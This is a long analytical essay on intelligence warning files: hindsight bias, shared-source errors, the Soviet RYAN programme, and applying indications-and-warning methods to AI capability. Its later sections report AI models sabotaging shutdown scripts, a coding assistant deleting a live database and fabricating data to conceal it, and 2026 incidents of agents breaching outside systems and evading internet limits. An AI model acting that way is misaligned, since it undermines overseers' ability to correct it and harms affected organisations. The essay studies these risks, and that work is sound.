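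Before President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also asked Israeli students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. Of those asked three to six months later to recall their estimates, 84 per cent remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to things they believed had happened.

Grabo defended the indications chronology partly on the grounds that more of its items nearly always turned out to be relevant than people had realised. These results weaken that defence, because people who know that a war followed tend to see relevance in the items whether or not it is there. But a dated file protects well against false memories like the students', provided nobody rewrites it afterwards.

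### Collecting what fits

An analyst who starts a file to look for attack preparations may record every cancelled leave but no leave that went ahead. The file will then grow more alarming whatever the adversary does.

Selection can also make a file too reassuring. Before Egypt attacked in October 1973, the head of Israeli military intelligence, Eli Zeira, watched Egyptian airfields for preparations, because Egypt's Soviet-based doctrine called for opening a war with a bombing campaign. But Egypt had decided that this would lose it too many aircraft, and planned to start by sending ground forces across the Suez Canal instead. Israeli analysts also believed that Egypt would not fight until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles, a condition Egypt had since dropped.

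The analysts' knowledge of earlier years made matters worse. Egypt had held yearly exercises near the canal since the late 1960s, so another troop buildup looked normal. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was mobilising reservists for the exercise, then publicly announced that it had released 20,000 of them. An adversary who knows that analysts compare this year with last year can use the comparison to deceive them. Grabo listed vulnerability to deception among the problems that remained after the Cold War.

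A better comparison with earlier exercises would show how this year's differs, but the analyst has to suspect this year's exercise before he will look for the differences.

### Counting one source many times

An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. He had made the story up. According to the WMD Commission's 2005 report, the DIA distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. A second source seemed to support part of his story. The DIA decided in May 2002 that the second source was a fabricator but never withdrew his original report, and officials kept using it.

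An analyst who searched the files would therefore have found a long run of reports and what looked like separate confirmation. False confirmation can also arise when one service passes an agent's story to two allies, and each ally repeats it without naming the agent.

When several reports rely on one source, people are not good at allowing for it. In a 2019 experiment, the psychologists Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil had people read news articles that made the same prediction. Readers were about as confident in the prediction when all the articles relied on one source as when each had its own.

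Daily reports can repeat a single source too, as they did on Iraq. A cumulative file at least puts the repetitions side by side, where someone can notice them, but only if each entry includes the original source of the information.

### More information, more confidence

In 1973 the psychologist Paul Slovic studied eight experienced horse-race handicappers, who predict results from records of past performance. He showed them a list of 88 kinds of information about a horse and its earlier races, and each man chose the five he most wanted, then the 10, 20 and 40 he considered most useful. Slovic then gave them real data from 40 past races, with the names removed. They predicted each race four times, using five, 10, 20 and then 40 items, and said how confident they were.

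With five items they picked the winner about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing, and their average confidence was about 19 per cent. With 40 items they were no more accurate, but their confidence rose to about 31 per cent.

Heuer used this study to argue that intelligence analysts often need better assumptions more than they need more information. But the study had only eight handicappers, and they received the items they most wanted first. The later items mostly described the same horses in more detail, whereas a warning analyst's new report may describe something that had not happened a month earlier. Slovic's result is therefore better evidence against piling up detail than against following events over time.

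### Losing the audience

False alarms make people less likely to respond to the next warning. The best figures come from weather forecasting, where the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes for the years 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed more people in areas where earlier warnings had often been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent.

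In Israel, similarly, the army partly mobilised in the spring of 1973 because Egypt seemed to be preparing to attack. Zeira had thought war unlikely, and he was right. This gave his doubts more authority in October, when Egypt did attack.

An analyst who rereads old reports does not have to issue more warnings. He can tell officials that the danger has risen from small to moderate and explain what would raise it further. But officials may hear this as another alarm, and if they hear one every month, they will probably stop paying attention, even if each judgment is reasonable.

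### What RYAN officers had to look for

The strongest counterexample to Grabo's argument is RYAN, a Soviet programme named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". It had a permanent watch, a detailed indicator list, officers in many countries and a central staff, and it collected supposed signs of an American attack that nobody was planning.

*A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer 1997), a CIA monograph, traces the programme to May 1981, when Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of its officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. He ordered the KGB and Soviet military intelligence to work together to look for the preparations. KGB stations abroad received their first instructions that November. In February 1983 Moscow called the task "of particularly grave importance" and told station chiefs to organise a continual watch, using all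 their operational staff.

The new urgency came partly from the Pershing II, an American missile due to arrive in West Germany late that year. The KGB expected it to reach targets in the Soviet Union in four to six minutes, so Soviet leaders wanted to learn of an attack before the missiles took off.

The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists 292 indicators for officers to look for, covering politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. One of them, the order to launch the missiles, would have come too late to be much use as a warning. Others would have been grave, such as the removal of nuclear weapons from storage, but many had ordinary explanations.

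| Sign in the KGB's catalogue | What else could cause it |
|---|---|
| Unusually many official cars parked at the White House | A state visit or budget talks |
| Officials working evenings and Sundays | A crisis somewhere else |
| Ministers and their families returning early from holiday | A domestic emergency |
| Much more anti-Soviet propaganda | Anger at something the Soviet Union had done |
| Leave bans and fully fuelled vehicles at bases | An exercise |

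In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and American leaders denounced Moscow for weeks. By the catalogue's standard, their anger was a sign of war. In late October a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut, and two days later the United States invaded Grenada, so any officer watching car parks in Washington that week would have had a lot of activity to report.

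An officer could leave an item on the political list unreported, but the list had no entries for signs that would count against an attack, such as a president going on holiday as planned. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later said that another item required his station to watch for a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were not paid.

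### How the demand shaped the reports

Gordievsky and the historian Christopher Andrew wrote that KGB stations felt obliged to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. Moscow took the reports seriously and asked for more. Gordievsky was a defector and his account may be slanted, but others inside the system described similar pressure. Yuri Shvets, who served in the KGB's Washington station, recalled that RYAN took up an inordinate amount of time and that its reports went into daily briefing books for the Politburo.

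Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, claimed in his memoirs that he had found RYAN a "burdensome waste of time". He nevertheless gave it a special staff and a situation room that operated day and night. Wolf (1984) sounded much keener in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, where he fully agreed with the KGB's approach and promised to revise the East German catalogue to match the Soviet one. He may have been hiding his doubts in 1984 or inventing them later, but in either case Moscow would have seen an ally who agreed.

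The United States may have supplied some of the evidence that Soviet officers asked their agents to find. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review declassified in 2015, cites an FBI comment about double agents, who seemed to work for the Soviet bloc while the United States controlled them. Some had passed on military material that a reader could take as evidence of plans for a pre-emptive attack.

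Some of the alarming events were real. From early 1981 American aircraft flew towards Soviet airspace at irregular intervals and turned away at the last moment, to keep Soviet commanders uncertain. According to Fischer, 83 allied ships crossed the North Atlantic undetected in an exercise that year, and in April 1983 navy aircraft simulated a bombing run over a small Soviet-held island in the Kurils. A careful Soviet analyst had to put these events in the file, but he would have been wrong to treat them as steps towards an attack, because their purpose was to intimidate.

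### How the KGB scored the danger

The KGB also used a computer model, which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described from intelligence reports. The model had 40,000 weighted elements, based on the military, economic and political factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the Politburo reportedly received results once a month.

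The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and rated the Soviet Union against it. The KGB considered a Soviet score of 60 safe and 70 desirable. If the score fell below 40, the KGB would tell the leadership that it could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

This number measured relative strength, not whether the Americans were preparing to attack. The KGB's analysts assumed that a much stronger United States might be tempted to strike, so a weak Soviet harvest could presumably make war look more likely even if nothing had changed in Washington. The board did not explain whether reports from the field affected the score, and it found no evidence that Soviet war plans depended on the score. However, an American estimate of 1988 suggested that the results might have added to the urgency at KGB headquarters.

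The KGB saw some of these dangers. At the August 1984 meeting in Berlin, General Shapkin of its foreign intelligence branch warned against being misled by the number of indicators. According to Wolf, the KGB gave officers abroad a general task instead of the full list, partly for secrecy and partly to stop them from sending stock phrases.

Another of its rules probably made double counting harder to detect. Before raw reports reached the new RYAN division in Moscow, other staff had to remove anything that could identify the source. This protected agents, but the division's analysts might not have known when two reports came from the same person.

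### What historians dispute

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a yearly command exercise that ended in a simulated release of nuclear weapons. According to Gordievsky, KGB headquarters told its stations in Western Europe on 8 or 9 November that American forces there had gone on alert, though they had not. Headquarters listed several possible explanations, including the Beirut bombing and the start of a countdown to nuclear war, and asked the stations to check.

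A CIA analysis of December 1983 said that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war. American estimates in May and August 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington that gets government records released, has published the 1983 analysis.

The 1990 review found these judgments far too confident. The board pointed to unusual Soviet measures, including a heightened alert for air units in East Germany and Poland during Able Archer. It granted that some had harmless explanations, but thought that "taken in totality" they strongly indicated a real fear among some Soviet leaders. It wrote that the United States might have inadvertently put relations on "a hair trigger".

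The board used cumulative analysis to argue that the Soviet alarm was genuine, so its argument is open to the objections in this section. It knew more in 1990 than analysts had known in 1984, and it went looking for a pattern. It did call its account a plausible interpretation and ask for further study, which the 1984 estimates might also have done.

Fischer agreed that the fear was genuine but doubted that Able Archer had brought the world close to war. One American expert asked several senior Soviet political and military officials about the exercise, and none had heard of it. The warning message was also missing from the KGB cables that Gordievsky published. The National Security Archive suggests that Soviet talk of war expressed real fear and was also propaganda.

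The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that RYAN was nowhere near operational in November 1983. The East German note partly supports him. The KGB created its central RYAN division only in July 1984, with 50 of the 300 posts set aside for the programme, and was still working out how it should operate. But KGB stations had been under orders to look for warning signs since 1981. Moscow may well have been gathering alarming reports for three years before it had a proper system for judging them.

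RYAN is therefore good evidence that a government's own orders can produce a misleading file, but much weaker evidence that the file nearly caused a war.

### Safeguards and how far they have been tested

The remedies are mostly simple, but none seems to have been properly tested on a real warning file. The available experiments tested similar ideas on other tasks.

The analyst should record signs that no attack is coming as carefully as signs that one is. Rainer Rupp, an East German agent at NATO headquarters, said later that during Able Archer he had reported that there were no preparations for an attack. A catalogue that lists only signs of attack has no obvious place for such a report.

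In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people with strong views on the death penalty to read studies for and against it. Asking readers to be unbiased made no difference, but they were less biased when the researchers told them to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

Heuer designed a more formal method, in which analysts list several hypotheses and check each piece of evidence against all of them. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested it on 50 intelligence analysts in 2018. Analysts trained in the method were slightly less accurate than those who were not, whereas averaging several analysts' judgments improved accuracy substantially. This suggests that a column for contrary signs is worth having, but that filling it in will not by itself produce a good judgment.

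The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wanted estimates on the gravest questions to set out each main explanation, its probability, and the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Under this approach, an analyst in 1984 could have thought Soviet talk of war was probably propaganda and still advised NATO to be careful with its exercises. The approach seems sensible, but the board offered no test of it.

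Each item also needs a record of its original source. If the source's identity must stay secret, the agency can assign a code number, so that analysts can see when two reports share a source without learning who it is. The 2019 experiment shows why readers need help recognizing shared sources, but it did not test whether code numbers would improve warning judgments.

Removing unreliable reports from the file is harder, because Grabo wanted analysts to keep doubtful ones. Analysts can keep these reports but mark them as doubtful. When an agency learns that a source has lied, it should withdraw his reports and find every later paper that relied on them. The DIA's failure to do this with a source who supposedly corroborated Curveball's claims is a good argument for the rule, though one case doesn't show how well the rule works.

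Analysts should also review the file on fixed dates, not only when they are already worried. The board complained that signs of the Soviet war scare appeared in the early 1980s but that the agencies did not write an estimate on it until May 1984. The nearest test of regular review comes from forecasting tournaments. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues reported in 2020 that people who revised their forecasts often, in small steps, were the most accurate, though they may have been more accurate because they were more diligent.

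Finally, somebody who did not build the file should read it. Bruner and Potter's experiment with blurred slides supports this indirectly. In a 2001 study of group discussion, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that someone who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate. A manager would therefore probably do better to give the dated items to a colleague who has not yet seen the analyst's conclusion than to order a member of the team to argue against it.

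## Tracking the gradual growth of AI capability

Every file described so far, including the KGB's, was about an adversary that might decide to attack. People who follow the growth of artificial intelligence (AI) have no single decision to detect. Thousands of people make decisions as companies keep releasing slightly better models, and after a few years the models can do things that few people expected.

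By 1972 the agencies had dropped slow programmes such as submarine building from their indicator lists, because such programmes had at best a doubtful connection with a coming war. The same rule would exclude most AI progress. An analyst who wants to track that progress has to compare measurements over years as well as watch for sudden events.

### Surprise without an attacker

In *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a CIA training aid, a senior analyst sorted more than two dozen intelligence surprises since 1939 into three types. "Sudden hostile action" is a deliberate act by one actor, such as the attack on Pearl Harbor. A "system shock" is the rapid, unplanned breakdown of a government or economy, such as the fall of the Shah of Iran. A "tectonic transformation", such as the Industrial Revolution or China's growth since the late 1970s, builds up over years or decades until it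 has changed a whole economy, technology or military balance.

According to the aid's chapter on sudden hostile action, Grabo reduced her research to five risk factors for a surprise attack: the attacker's commitment to a goal, whether force could achieve it, his capabilities, his other options and the risk as he sees it. Most of these are about what the attacker wants or believes, and only the capabilities factor applies easily to a technology. Elsewhere in the chapter, the CIA analyst advised that the trend in an actor's capabilities matters as much as their level at any one time.

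People usually know what is driving a tectonic transformation, but they are surprised by its consequences, which are spread too widely for any observer to see them all. The analyst called such change "hidden in plain sight" and thought that traditional intelligence sources were even less useful here than for system shocks. The change often ends in what the analyst called an epiphany, an event that suddenly reveals how much has changed. The atomic bomb is the aid's main example.

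The analyst wrote before modern language models existed, so applying the category to them is a later extension. It fits in the most important respect, because most people know that the models are improving but few agree on what will follow. It fits less well on speed, because important changes in AI can take months. Some of their effects may also arrive as system shocks.

Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in the Hoover Institution paper *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, also distinguish technological surprise from attack. A military surprise traditionally had a perpetrator who intended it. They argue that with some technologies the actors matter less than the impact, and that disruption can happen without anyone intending it. A technology can surprise a government by arriving early, spreading quickly, finding a use its makers never planned, or causing side effects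 decades later.

Their example of an early arrival is the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, which they say came at least five years ahead of intelligence estimates. That seems slightly overstated, because the CIA estimate they cite, from July 1948, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, about four years after the test.

The main worry is that a record of capabilities won't reveal how people will use them. Hobbyists bought small camera drones for years before soldiers in Ukraine used them to direct artillery and drop grenades. An analyst with a perfect record of the drones' range and battery life would still have had to imagine those uses. A record of AI test scores has the same limitation, so analysts also need a record of what people and models actually do.

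### An indicator list for loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, is the fullest published attempt to apply indications and warning to AI. It cites Patton's article on war indicators and keeps the old distinction between indicators and indications. In the paper, an indicator is a behaviour that could signal progress towards a loss of control, and an indication is a documented case of that behaviour. It defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results.

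They list seven indicators:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to comply
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the system's operators
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere
- drift, a gradual loss of good behaviour after release

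They say all seven have already appeared in experiments, academic research or real use. In one experiment by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials. Telling models more clearly that shutdown took priority made sabotage less common but did not eliminate it in every model.

Such experiments are useful, but researchers designed them to find the behaviour. They are more like testing whether a regiment could reach the border in a day than seeing it move there. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues partly allow for this with a warning scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviour appears only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, level 3 a consistent pattern of them, and level 4 widespread incidents or measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work. The group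 took no position on the current level.

The scale would be hard to use as it stands because the table does not make clear how many of a level's conditions have to be met. One of the group's cases is a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025 and, by their account, produced false data to hide it. They saw deception, concealment and a rudimentary form of self-preservation in the event, which also did some harm. Those features fit level 4, although the table puts isolated incidents at level 2.

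The scale also has no rule for moving down. If a company fixes a fault, the documented case stays on the list, and the list includes no evidence that control is working. The KGB's catalogue had a similar gap. A fairer file would include trials in which a model accepted shutdown and months in which a widely used system caused no incident, provided that someone was monitoring for incidents.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect people to lose control gradually as models gain influence in many small ways, so they want continuous monitoring after release. But they track only how systems behave, and a model may behave well while becoming far more capable, which increases the harm it could do if it later misbehaved.

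*From benchmark to threat model using capability trajectories*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, deals more directly with capability. It compares the present with 1941, when American agencies each held different pieces of the intelligence on Japan. Today's pieces include test scores, forecasts from the research group Epoch AI and experiments on deceptive models. The problem, according to the post, is that the people who produce them do not discuss strategic threats with each other.

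This resembles Grabo's complaint about scattered evidence, but the comparison with 1941 is weak. As Wohlstetter showed, the signals of that year stood out only after the attack, and nobody yet knows which of today's results will matter. Most of today's results are also public, so anyone with enough time can collect them in one file, which no American officer could have done with the Japanese intercepts.

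### Launch news and running totals

News about AI mostly follows model launches. A company publishes a table of results in which its new model does well, reporters ask whether the model is a breakthrough or a disappointment, and a few weeks later the cycle repeats with another company. Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that many claims of breakthroughs exaggerate the evidence and do not hold up under independent testing.

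A series measures every model in the same way. Epoch's Capabilities Index, for example, combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch uses the pattern of results to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that took different tests. The size of a point is arbitrary. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

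Between December 2025 and April 2026, the record on this index rose from 154.7 (GPT-5.2 Pro) to 161.3 (GPT-5.5 Pro), in six steps of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 1.7, 0.7 and 2.7 points. The first three steps added only 1.5 points, and a reader could reasonably have concluded that little was changing. After all six, the total gain was 6.6 points, more than a quarter of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

A newspaper that reported only gains of two points or more would have covered the last step and left out the other 3.9 points, about 59 per cent of the total.

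Each score is an estimate, and a step of 0.3 points is probably well within the error. Record scores also tend to rise by luck as more models are tested. If twenty equally good models each had a random error of about one point, the highest score would on average be nearly two points above their true level. Luck of that size could explain several of the smaller steps, but hardly the total of 6.6 points.

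A total can also grow large without progress speeding up. Epoch puts the trend since 2024 at about 14 or 15 points a year, or roughly five or six points over the same months, so the gain was at most slightly above normal. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 167, a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5. Because growth is normal here, an analyst using a cumulative sum chart would have to add up departures from the trend.

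A warning should include both the level of AI capability and its rate of growth. Officials need to know the level, which has risen a great deal, when deciding how well to protect hospitals from AI-assisted hacking. They also need the rate to judge whether AI has begun to accelerate its own development, and on this index that rate has been fairly steady since 2024.

Following a series of releases can also make a launch less surprising. Langan Riekhof and Lin describe the Chinese company DeepSeek's unveiling as a strategic shock in Washington, because it overturned the assumption that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. The shock came in January 2025 with a model called R1, but DeepSeek had previewed R1 in November 2024 and released the strong general model it was built on in late December. Someone tracking its releases would have had several weeks to question the assumption.

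### How METR measures a time horizon

Index points are hard to picture, so many people prefer a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR finds out how long a skilled person takes to do each of a set of tasks, mainly in software. It then has models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which its curve falls to 50 per cent.

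In simplified form, the curve is:

log-odds of success = β × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and β is how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6 will succeed on about 77 per cent of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and about 23 per cent of four-hour tasks. If we require 80 per cent success, its horizon shrinks to about 12 minutes.

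The horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, not by how long the model works, which may be only a few minutes. A model that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough to replace that person. The tasks also have clear instructions and a definite way to check the answer, which much real work lacks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released in February 2025), 214 minutes for GPT-5, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025). The calculated growth rate depends heavily on which years are included.

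| Readings used | Time for the horizon to double | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| UK AI Security Institute, from METR's 80 per cent horizons | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Someone who quotes only the fastest or slowest of these figures can make the same history look alarming or rather dull.

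### Breaks in the series

METR changed its collection of tasks in January 2026. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 137 minutes on the old tasks to 214 on the new ones, although the model was the same. Opus 4.5's rose less, from 289 minutes to 320. Opus 4.5's time horizon was therefore about 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old tasks and about 1.5 times on the new ones. An analyst who mistakenly compared GPT-5's old figure with Opus 4.5's new one would get 2.3.

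In March 2026 METR corrected a fault in how it fitted the curve, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. Someone who compared the chart in February and April could have thought the models had got worse.

These changes improved the measurements, but they require anyone who keeps the series to record which version each figure comes from, as a warning analyst records the source of a report, and to recalculate old figures where possible. Saving the earlier figures would also help, because people made decisions using them.

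The most serious break came in the spring, when the models began to be too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR had few very long tasks. When a model succeeds on most of the long ones, too few harder tasks remain to show the length at which its success rate drops to half, and one more success or failure can move the estimate by hours. METR's first figure for Opus 4.6 had a range of about 6 to 98 hours. In May, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. It published further figures in June but did not consider them robust. By early October, it had apparently published no horizon for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

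This looks like a lull on a chart. The danger resembles the one Grabo saw when visible preparations stop before an attack, though METR does not describe it that way. Suppose the true horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and doubled every four months. It would have reached 24 hours in June and 48 in October, and METR's tasks could not have measured either figure reliably. If progress had stopped in the spring, the chart could have looked much the same. The missing readings are therefore very little evidence of either continued growth or a halt, and an analyst should mark those months as unmeasured instead of extending a flat line or the old curve.

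SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software, was long one of the most quoted tests of AI capability. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that models had seen some of its problems in training. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty checks that rejected correct answers, so some of the models' apparent failures were errors in the test.

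FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, also needed revision, and in June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. The best score on the hardest tier was about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the revised set, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models.

The same model can get very different scores on the same day, depending on the software used to run it. ARC Prize, which runs tests of unfamiliar puzzles, gave Astra 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with its standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. ARC Prize treats the lower score as comparable with other companies' models, so it belongs in the series. The higher score is better evidence of what a determined user might get out of the model,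 which also matters for warning.

### Evidence that points the other way

A file on AI should include contrary evidence, just as a file on an army should. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. General indexes of AI capability were still rising at the time. If he is right, people who expect AI to speed up its own development soon should be less confident, because that would depend most on its research ability.

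His reading is compatible with Epoch's index, which averages many skills and can rise while one of them stays flat. A less comforting possibility is that the test is too hard to detect improvement. A hard test cannot measure progress among models that all fail it, just as an easy one cannot measure very strong models, so scores may stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. To find out which explanation is right, OpenAI would need to include easier research tasks or give credit for partly completed ones.

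OpenAI's own account was more optimistic. On 6 September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that could do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. But Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's agents, which are models that can use software and take a series of actions by themselves, had still needed human intervention in more than half of their successful tasks of four to eight hours. A table of successes alone would not show how much help the agents had.

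Results from real work have often been more modest than test scores. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers, who took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have since improved much, so that figure is now mainly useful as a warning about self-reports. When METR tried to continue the work, it had trouble recruiting developers who would do half their tasks without AI. Those who refused probably gained most from AI, which made the later results hard to compare with the first.

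The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. More code is evidence that people use the tools heavily, but much weaker evidence that they produce more software that people want.

The rise in the indexes still matters, because the two kinds of evidence are useful for different purposes. Someone worried about hacking should give more weight to tests of hacking than to whether developers finish earlier, though the reverse is probably true for someone forecasting the effects on employment.

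### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had reached or attacked outside computer systems without permission. Following Grabo's rule, the table lists the incidents in the order they happened, as far as public dates allow.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became known |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three outside organisations during badly configured tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
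| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out |
| OpenAI's agents probe US government websites | Summer | OpenAI disclosed it by 25 September |
| An OpenAI agent gets past limits on its internet access during training | 20 September | OpenAI disclosed it by 25 September |

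Anthropic's breaches had begun by the end of April, at least three months before the public heard of them. Because the news of them came two weeks after news of the attack on Hugging Face, someone following the reports might have thought that the trouble started at OpenAI in July and then spread. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident on 9 September, and the table will probably need earlier entries as companies go back through their records.

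One event can also produce many reports. On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, all published accounts of the Hugging Face attack. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and thought these agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Analysts can use the three accounts to add detail and partly check one against another, but they should record them as one incident.

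The list is not yet good evidence that models became more dangerous each month. Companies ran more agents in 2026 than before, and after July they had strong reasons to look for incidents they had missed. Either change would lengthen the list even if each agent's behavior stayed the same. To calculate a rate, an analyst would need the number of comparable runs that ended without an incident, which the companies do not routinely publish.

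A repeated test can supply such a rate because it counts failures out of all attempts, which a list of incidents cannot do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran OpenAI's models in a fully simulated network and recorded how often they attacked targets outside their instructions. According to The Next Web, a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is only one test, and the public version of Astra has safeguards.

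The incidents also expose a gap in the warning scale for loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues separate behaviour in research from behaviour in real use, which they treat as more serious. In the breaches at Anthropic and the attack on Hugging Face, the systems were being tested but broke into real organisations. An analyst who classed these cases as research would put them at the bottom of the scale.

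### Who keeps the record

No public body appears to keep one file with all of this in it. Several organisations keep parts.

The UK AI Security Institute is the closest thing to a warning staff, because it tests models from several companies, sometimes before release, and can repeat the same tests year after year. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states that models could complete about half of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly 10 per cent in early 2024. In May 2026 the institute reported that results on its cyber tasks had exceeded the earlier trend. It publishes only some of its findings, and its access to models before release depends largely on the companies' cooperation.

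The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews existing research instead of running tests, so it is closer to an estimate than to a warning file. The first edition came out in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed in October and November, because yearly publication had proved too slow for the field, and the second edition came out in February 2026.

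The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, is the best-known public collection of AI incidents. Its editors group reports on the same event under a single entry and record the date of the event separately from the dates of the reports, as Grabo would have wanted. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from the news. It covers far more material, but its totals rise and fall with journalists' interest. Neither collection can include incidents that companies keep secret.

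Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days of discovery. The deadline runs from discovery, so if nobody notices a breach for three months, the state may not learn of it until more than three months after it happened.

*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion article in the Oman Observer, proposes an American council more like the old Watch Committee. Company technical leaders would meet every week with senior intelligence and security officials to consider incidents, near misses and newly found capabilities. The council would assemble "weak signals" and force decisions before the evidence was complete.

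The proposed council strikingly resembles the Watch Committee, though perhaps by accident, and the committee's history suggests two difficulties. The first is that company leaders would sit beside the officials assessing their products. At the National Indications Center, agency reviewers could block a paper that contradicted what their agencies had already published, and a company about to start selling a model would have a stronger motive to object. The second is that the council would need staff to maintain the file between meetings. The Watch Committee had no such staff until 1954.
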